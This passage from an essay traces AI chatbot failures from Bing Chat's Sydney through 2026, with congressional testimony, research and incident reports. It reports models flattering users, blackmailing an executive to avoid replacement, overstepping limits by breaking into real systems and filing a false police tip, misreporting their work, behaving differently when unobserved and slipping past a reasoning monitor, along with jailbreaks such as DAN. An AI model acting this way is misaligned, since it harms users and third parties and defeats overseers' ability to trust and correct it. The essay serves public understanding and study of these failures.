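Russell printed four of Sydney's declarations of love to Roose in his written testimony to support a claim that language models may be forming goals of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are". He argued that people choose their words for a purpose, such as selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, and that a model that learns to imitate the words may also learn the purposes, just as it learns to switch between languages. In his account, something in a conversation can then trigger one of these purposes, and the model will choose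 its next words to achieve it. He thought that something Roose wrote had triggered the "marry me" goal, and that this was why Sydney kept returning to the subject when Roose tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages.

Sydney's persistence fits Russell's suggestion that a goal had been activated, but it also fits McGregor's simpler explanation that the chatbot was continuing its own earlier lines. The passages Russell chose arguably favour McGregor, because they are terrible persuasion. Sydney tells Roose that "you're you, and I'm me", then says much the same in a slightly different order. A person with a goal usually tries something else when the first approach fails, whereas a model stuck in a pattern repeats it. Russell wrote only that the goal "appears" to have been activated, and his broader point, that nobody can look inside the model and check, holds under either explanation.

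Doubts about how Microsoft trained Bing Chat do little to weaken his argument. He was objecting to training by imitation, and if Microsoft left out feedback training, Sydney was almost purely a product of imitation. He had separate evidence for calling RLHF "highly porous". Students at MIT had got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour, along with ways to make them. He did not mention DAN in his testimony, though it was the obvious example of a porous safeguard.

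Russell asked Congress for an agency to regulate AI, licences for developers, a way to shut systems down, and a rule requiring companies to withdraw any system that behaves unacceptably. His examples of unacceptable behaviour were copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping to make biological weapons and defaming real people. Under such a rule, Sydney's accusation that an Associated Press reporter had committed a murder would have been a good reason to withdraw Bing Chat, but its declaration of love to Roose would not.

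The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Russell mentioned Roose's conversation with Sydney in his written testimony but not in his opening statement, and that the senators did not raise it in two rounds of questions. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians in Nashville. When Josh Hawley talked about control, he meant control by Google, Microsoft and Meta.

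Hawley touched indirectly on how ChatGPT had become so well-mannered. He entered into the record a Wall Street Journal article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI, for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He was angry about their pay and treatment, but did not address whether the resulting safeguards worked.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, came closest to the subject. He said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary", and that the image of a machine "out of control" held their attention. He connected this fear with science fiction and with the fake recording of his voice that he had played at an earlier hearing, but he did not mention any chatbot that had misbehaved.

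Amodei, whose company Anthropic sold a chatbot, told the senators that alignment methods were unreliable. He explained that Anthropic trains its model on a written set of principles, and added, "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles". He had already told them that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. Microsoft's Kevin Scott had made much the same point to Roose in February to defend Bing Chat, but Amodei used it to argue for funding research into testing.

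### Whether any rule followed

No rule can be traced to Sydney with any confidence. AI companies made their White House commitments four days before the July 2023 Senate hearing. Russell complained that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to the worst kinds of behaviour, and Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier, to let people sue AI companies, grew out of Congress's regrets about social media. The European Parliament and governments were adding a section on large language models to the EU's AI Act, but Russell attributed this to the arrival of the technology, which the original drafters had not expected.

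Incident reporting was the idea that best fits Bing Chat. Blumenthal pointed out that airlines must report failures, while an AI company that discovers something alarming can keep it to itself. All three witnesses supported a duty to report, and Russell noted that nobody can order a recall until someone reports the fault. Nobody in that discussion mentioned the connection to the complaint from India, but it illustrates the problem well, since Microsoft did not have to tell anyone about the complaint before launching the product to a much larger public.

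Senators were still discussing alignment in December 2023, when the Senate held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Russell contributed again, with a statement based partly on his July testimony (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*).

In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, wrote that policymakers increasingly understand misuse and have begun to deal with it, but know less about misalignment. He gave no data, so this is one observer's impression, though he works in Washington.

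The 2023 hearing makes this impression plausible. Amodei listed three kinds of risk and chose to focus on the danger that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Legislators have long experience writing laws against people who misuse things, but it is harder to write a law about a system that does something nobody asked for. Blumenthal was a partial exception to the focus on misuse. He warned in his opening statement of a machine that resists being switched off, and later asked whether the law should require a way to shut AI systems down.

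If Musheno is right, DAN probably made more sense to lawmakers than Sydney did. A jailbreak is a kind of misuse, in which a user breaks the rules and the company has to stop them. Bing Chat's hostility to someone looking for a film was a clear case of misalignment, and it was widely publicized. Yet three years later, Musheno still thought he needed to define misalignment for policymakers, and he was still recommending that companies report such incidents.

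He does not use Bing Chat as an example, although it misbehaved in ordinary interactions. His examples come from laboratory tests in which researchers tried to provoke deception or blackmail, and he warns readers twice that these are not ordinary interactions. He comes closest to Bing Chat when he remarks that a model can behave worse after repeated prompts about itself or about emotionally sensitive subjects, which fairly describes Roose's conversation with it on Valentine's Day.

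## 2024 to 2026: later chatbot failures, hostile and polite

Public concern about AI has hardly changed since the summer of 2023, but chatbots have kept failing, often in new ways. A few later failures were as hostile as Sydney and visible to anyone. In many of the more recent cases, the system stayed polite while doing something wrong, and the public usually learned of it from the company that built it.

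### Copilot and Grok

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023. In February 2024 users began posting threatening replies from it. Some came from a character called SupremacyAGI, which demanded that users worship it. In another, which Bloomberg reported, Copilot told a user who had mentioned their post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. Bing Chat had written almost the same thing a year earlier, in one of the screenshots Hubinger collected.

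Microsoft blamed a small number of prompts written to bypass its safety systems and said the replies were "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". This is a good defence in the case of SupremacyAGI, since users were sharing a prompt that produced the character, much as they had shared DAN.

That explanation fits the case of Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, less well. He asked Copilot about ending his life, and after some encouraging words it suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for. Fraser was testing the chatbot but denied using any trick. Someone in real distress could have typed much the same question, and Microsoft could not have told the two apart.

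Microsoft strengthened its filters, and in August 2024 it removed Copilot's "creative" mode, through which some users could still reach the old model and, with effort, Sydney.

The most public outburst since Sydney came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, where it answers users in public. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Readers could be sure the screenshots were real because the posts had appeared on X under Grok's own account.

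Four days later xAI apologised and said that a change to the software around the model, which lasted 16 hours, had brought back some old hidden instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo the extremist posts in a thread, and the underlying model was not at fault. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please".

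Microsoft had also told Sydney to be "engaging", and Parakhin had similarly described a model that kept arguing because the user was arguing. xAI presumably meant its explanation to be reassuring, but it implies that a few careless sentences could undo whatever training had taught the model about Nazism.

It may also be incomplete. In an article listed in Branwen's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, the journalist Kelsey Piper blamed the training itself. She wrote in the headline that Musk had trained Grok to be right-wing and added, "We’re Lucky He Wasn’t More Subtle."

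Piper's headline makes a good point about warnings. Anyone can spot a chatbot that praises Hitler, but few users would notice one that leaned slightly towards its owner's opinions on every subject. Even the obvious failure did not stop the US Defense Department from announcing a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, two days after the apology, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

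### Sydney in later models

Branwen had predicted in February 2023 that Sydney would outlive Bing Chat. Microsoft could tame its own model and delete the name from its training text, he argued, but other companies would train their models on the web. Those models would learn the character from articles, tweets and screenshots about Sydney, and the right prompt would bring it back. He had already noticed a faster version of this loop in Bing Chat's web searches.

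In July 2024 Meta, which had played no part in Bing Chat, published Llama 3.1, a family of models that included a base model with 405 billion parameters. Its training text ran to the end of 2023, so it included about ten months of writing about Sydney. On 2 August a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that this base model could write a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice.

Roose then found that chatbots from several companies had come to describe him negatively. He wrote an article about trying to repair his reputation with them, in which he told them, "I come in peace."

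Branwen was right that the persona would survive, but the Llama rant is weak evidence that the model shares Sydney's desires. A base model can imitate any character that the web describes at length, including Sherlock Holmes. Text about misbehaving AIs may also change how a finished assistant acts when nobody has asked for Sydney, which would be worrying.

In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, tested this directly. They further trained an existing model on invented documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high training score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The documents discussed reward hacking but gave no examples. Some described Anthropic's Claude as prone to it, and others said Claude didn't do it. A model trained on the first kind became more sycophantic and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests that graded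 its code. Further training of the kind companies use on their products removed the most severe behavior.

In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training. They trained small models, of 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. They then counted how often the models chose the misaligned action in written scenarios. Extra text about misbehaving AIs raised the rate, while extra text about well-behaved ones cut it from 45% to 9%. Assistant training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. Models this small differ greatly from commercial chatbots, and choosing an action in a written scenario is easier than carrying it out, but the effect is large.

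In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version it threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies behaved similarly. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", and that it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

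The experiments make this explanation believable, but it remains Anthropic's belief about one model. It is also slightly convenient, since it puts the blame on the internet, which the company chose to train on.

Chatbot failures can also still affect later answers by the quicker route of web search. A week after Grok's outburst, xAI explained why the newly released Grok 4 was giving odd answers when users asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler".

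This complicates the idea that public failures are useful, because later models also learned about Sydney from the coverage. Nobody has shown that the harm is large in a finished product. Tice and colleagues found a remedy, adding text about well-behaved AIs to the training data, that would not require anyone to stop reporting the bad cases.

### How well refusals hold

Scott Alexander guessed in 2022 that refusals might one day be as good as ordinary computer security, with only spies and obsessives able to get past them. Government testers have since measured how close refusals have come to that standard.

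The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading companies' models. In a December 2025 report on trends, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But finding them had become much harder. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Protection still varied widely by company and subject.

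Walker, the student who wrote the first DAN prompt, had no special training and spent about an hour and a half on it. The comparison is rough, because the British testers were looking for something much more serious than an opinion about Hitler, but it does suggest that a casual user no longer has much chance of a jailbreak on the best-protected subjects.

Casual users can still jailbreak some other models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. OpenAI patched ChatGPT against DAN, but DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so it cannot patch the copies that other people are running.

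Companies have since reported further progress. In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. It cited offline tests and a programme of attacks by its own staff and outsiders. Figures from an official evaluator would be stronger evidence, since a company chooses which attacks to count, but the British institute's findings point in the same direction.

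So the weakness that DAN exposed has shrunk but not disappeared, as one would expect if training makes bad answers rarer without removing the ability to produce them. This concerns only users who ask for something harmful. Refusals don't protect someone who asks for something harmless and gets a bad result.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within two days users were posting examples of its absurd praise. The chatbot called a joke plan to sell excrement on sticks "genius". It told someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations over the following days.

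The company had added a new ingredient to feedback training, a score based on whether users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. It believed that this and some other changes, each of which had looked helpful, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified version of the arithmetic is

total score = main score + weight × predicted thumbs-up

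Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward model gives an honest criticism of a bad business plan 2.0 and a flattering answer 1.2, while their predicted approval scores are 0.3 and 0.9. If predicted approval has a weight of 1, the honest criticism scores higher overall, 2.3 to 2.1. If the weight is 2, the flattering answer scores higher, 3.0 to 2.6, even though the main reward model's scores have not changed.

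Before OpenAI released the update, it did well in automated tests, and the small sample of users who tried it liked it. A few of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used in the launch decision measured sycophancy, although researchers had been writing about it for years. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later admitted that this was a mistake.

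Guest and colleagues had illustrated this problem with their grasping robot. A system trained to please people will do well on a test that asks whether they are pleased. Sydney would not have passed such a test for long, because users don't give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells them they have not been good users.

The April update flattered users so crudely that they laughed at it, but milder flattery may be worse. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility. The boy died two weeks before the April update, so the suit concerns the normal GPT-4o, which most people thought was behaving well. Without the lawsuit, the public would not have known about those conversations.

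### Claude on other people's computers

A chatbot's flattery at least appears on the user's screen. By 2026 companies were also running their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and can affect people who have never used a chatbot.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the instructions forbade creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The message ended, "Please contact me if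 this information is relevant."

The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

No user was provoking the model, so the case is closer to the *Avatar* quarrel than to DAN. But anyone reading Sydney's tirade could see that something was wrong, whereas Claude's invented testimony reads as if a considerate neighbour had written it.

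The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had done minimal harm. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

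Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed over the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had kept writing that the targets were part of a simulation. It put the point more strongly in a letter to Congress, describing the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes the letter in a critic's list of complaints and notes that the company later walked it back.

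By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. After examining the records more thoroughly, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It classed both as misalignment. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe.

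The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of that record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, it was also more willing to admit that it might have done harm. Alexander's last worry in 2022 was about an AI that behaves differently when people are watching, though he thought ChatGPT was too dumb to do this. The result is a small piece of evidence of a kind that did not exist when he wrote, though it is far from the plotting he had in mind, and Anthropic described the model's answers as inconsistent.

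Some findings were more reassuring. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or escape oversight. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't told to conduct a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. Microsoft had made a similar claim about Copilot, but Anthropic made its claim after publishing the worst transcript in full.

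The UK AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour in its own security tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, and reported it on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and acknowledges that the actions affected real people and organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute found 19 such actions in total, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

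### A model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release at the end of September and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal about a model whose release the company had cancelled over safety concerns (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at being honest with users about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on making later models safer instead, and it released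 one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A user would have had trouble spotting either fault. Someone who asks an agent to test software and gets a polite but false report that the tests passed has no reason to doubt it unless they run the tests themselves.

The decision contrasts sharply with February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat despite warnings. Here the company found the fault first and gave up a launch because of it. The episode also shows that alignment can get worse from one model to the next while abilities improve, although chatbots had broadly become better behaved with each version since Sydney.

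Three weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave far less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

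METR's review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The criticism carries some extra weight because a reviewer working under a veto might be expected to be gentle.

METR's reason for calm also won't last, because the models keep getting more capable. Two weeks later, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

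### Who notices

These failures reached the public by different routes and at very different speeds.

| Failure | Who first made it public | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's threats, February 2024 | Users, with screenshots | Days or weeks |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | About two days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Anyone reading X | Hours |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | Anthropic | More than seven months |
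| Claude's false murder tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | Twelve weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its work | OpenAI | The model never reached users |

A simple formula helps explain the pattern. If a failure happens to *n* people, and each has a chance *p* of recognising it and posting about it, then

chance that the public hears of it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A chatbot's threats can become news even when they are rare, but its flattery has to be very common or ridiculous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 200 would post a threat from a chatbot. If it threatens 1,000 people, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them posts about it. Flattery is pleasant, and few people suspect it when they are the ones being flattered, so suppose only one in 100,000 would post about it. The chance of a post is then about 1% among 1,000 people but nearly 100% among a million, which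 is roughly what happened with GPT-4o.

For an agent's unauthorised actions, *n* may be one and *p* close to zero. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for eleven weeks and took it for spam. They could not have complained about an AI because they did not know one had written to them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only in August, while gathering records for METR, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and found nothing else as serious.

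The comparison has exceptions. A user can catch an agent deleting the wrong files, and some hostility happens in private, as it did during Sydney's early months in India. Even a public post may go unheeded, as Gupta's did.

### Has the illusion returned?

The illusion-of-control claim now looks stronger in one respect than it did in 2023. Bing Chat was weak evidence for it because the chatbot wasn't polite, so the episode could not show a polite manner hiding anything. Claude's false tip and the shelved Astra model are cases of what the critics described, because both models seemed fine on the surface but behaved badly. According to METR's review, a customer who found Claude pleasant and concluded that it posed little danger would probably have been right, but for a reason unrelated to its manners.

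The polls contain no sign that more polite chatbots have reassured people, so the public may not be under any illusion. But people can no longer easily judge chatbots for themselves. In February 2023 a newspaper reader could look at the *Avatar* quarrel and form an opinion of Bing Chat as good as most experts'. To form an opinion of Mythos 5, the same reader would have to follow an argument about whether a model's stated belief that it was in a simulation matched its internal state.

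Polished text can mislead experts too, and there is better evidence that it deceives them than that it deceives the public. OpenAI concluded from its data that users loved the sycophantic update, and it set aside the concerns of testers who had a bad feeling about it. Anthropic at first largely accepted its models' own account of why they had attacked real companies. It later tried a new kind of automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. People who think a courteous chatbot must be under control make a similar but cruder mistake.

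Sydney had greatly alarmed Hubinger, but by November 2025 he thought that most current models were "pretty well aligned" (Hubinger 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). He was still very worried about future ones. He knew about the blackmail tests, which he linked to in the same passage. Anthropic found the break-ins the following summer. They don't necessarily prove him wrong, since Anthropic sees them as severe examples of faults it already knew about. But they were worse than anything in its earlier reports, so even an informed and pessimistic insider had less evidence than he might have supposed.

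The opposing reading is that these failures are known only because disclosure has improved. Microsoft never published an investigation of Sydney, and took sixteen months to correct its account of the Indian tests. In 2025 OpenAI explained within a week how its training had gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic reported break-ins that no outsider had noticed, retracted its first explanation, and gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. A British government institute published embarrassing results about two American companies' products. The press covered all of this. If the illusion of control depends on failures staying hidden, companies that publish their worst transcripts are doing more to dispel it than the Sydney episode did.

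The number of reported failures is a poor guide to whether models are getting worse when reporting is also increasing. Part of the rise in 2026 must come from companies searching harder for failures, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows.

The companies still decide most of what outsiders see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could help competitors. It disclosed the January break-in after METR's investigation prompted it to assemble the records. Companies less open than Anthropic and OpenAI may have had similar incidents and not reported them, so a user who compares chatbots by their number of scandals could end up favoring the companies that disclose least.
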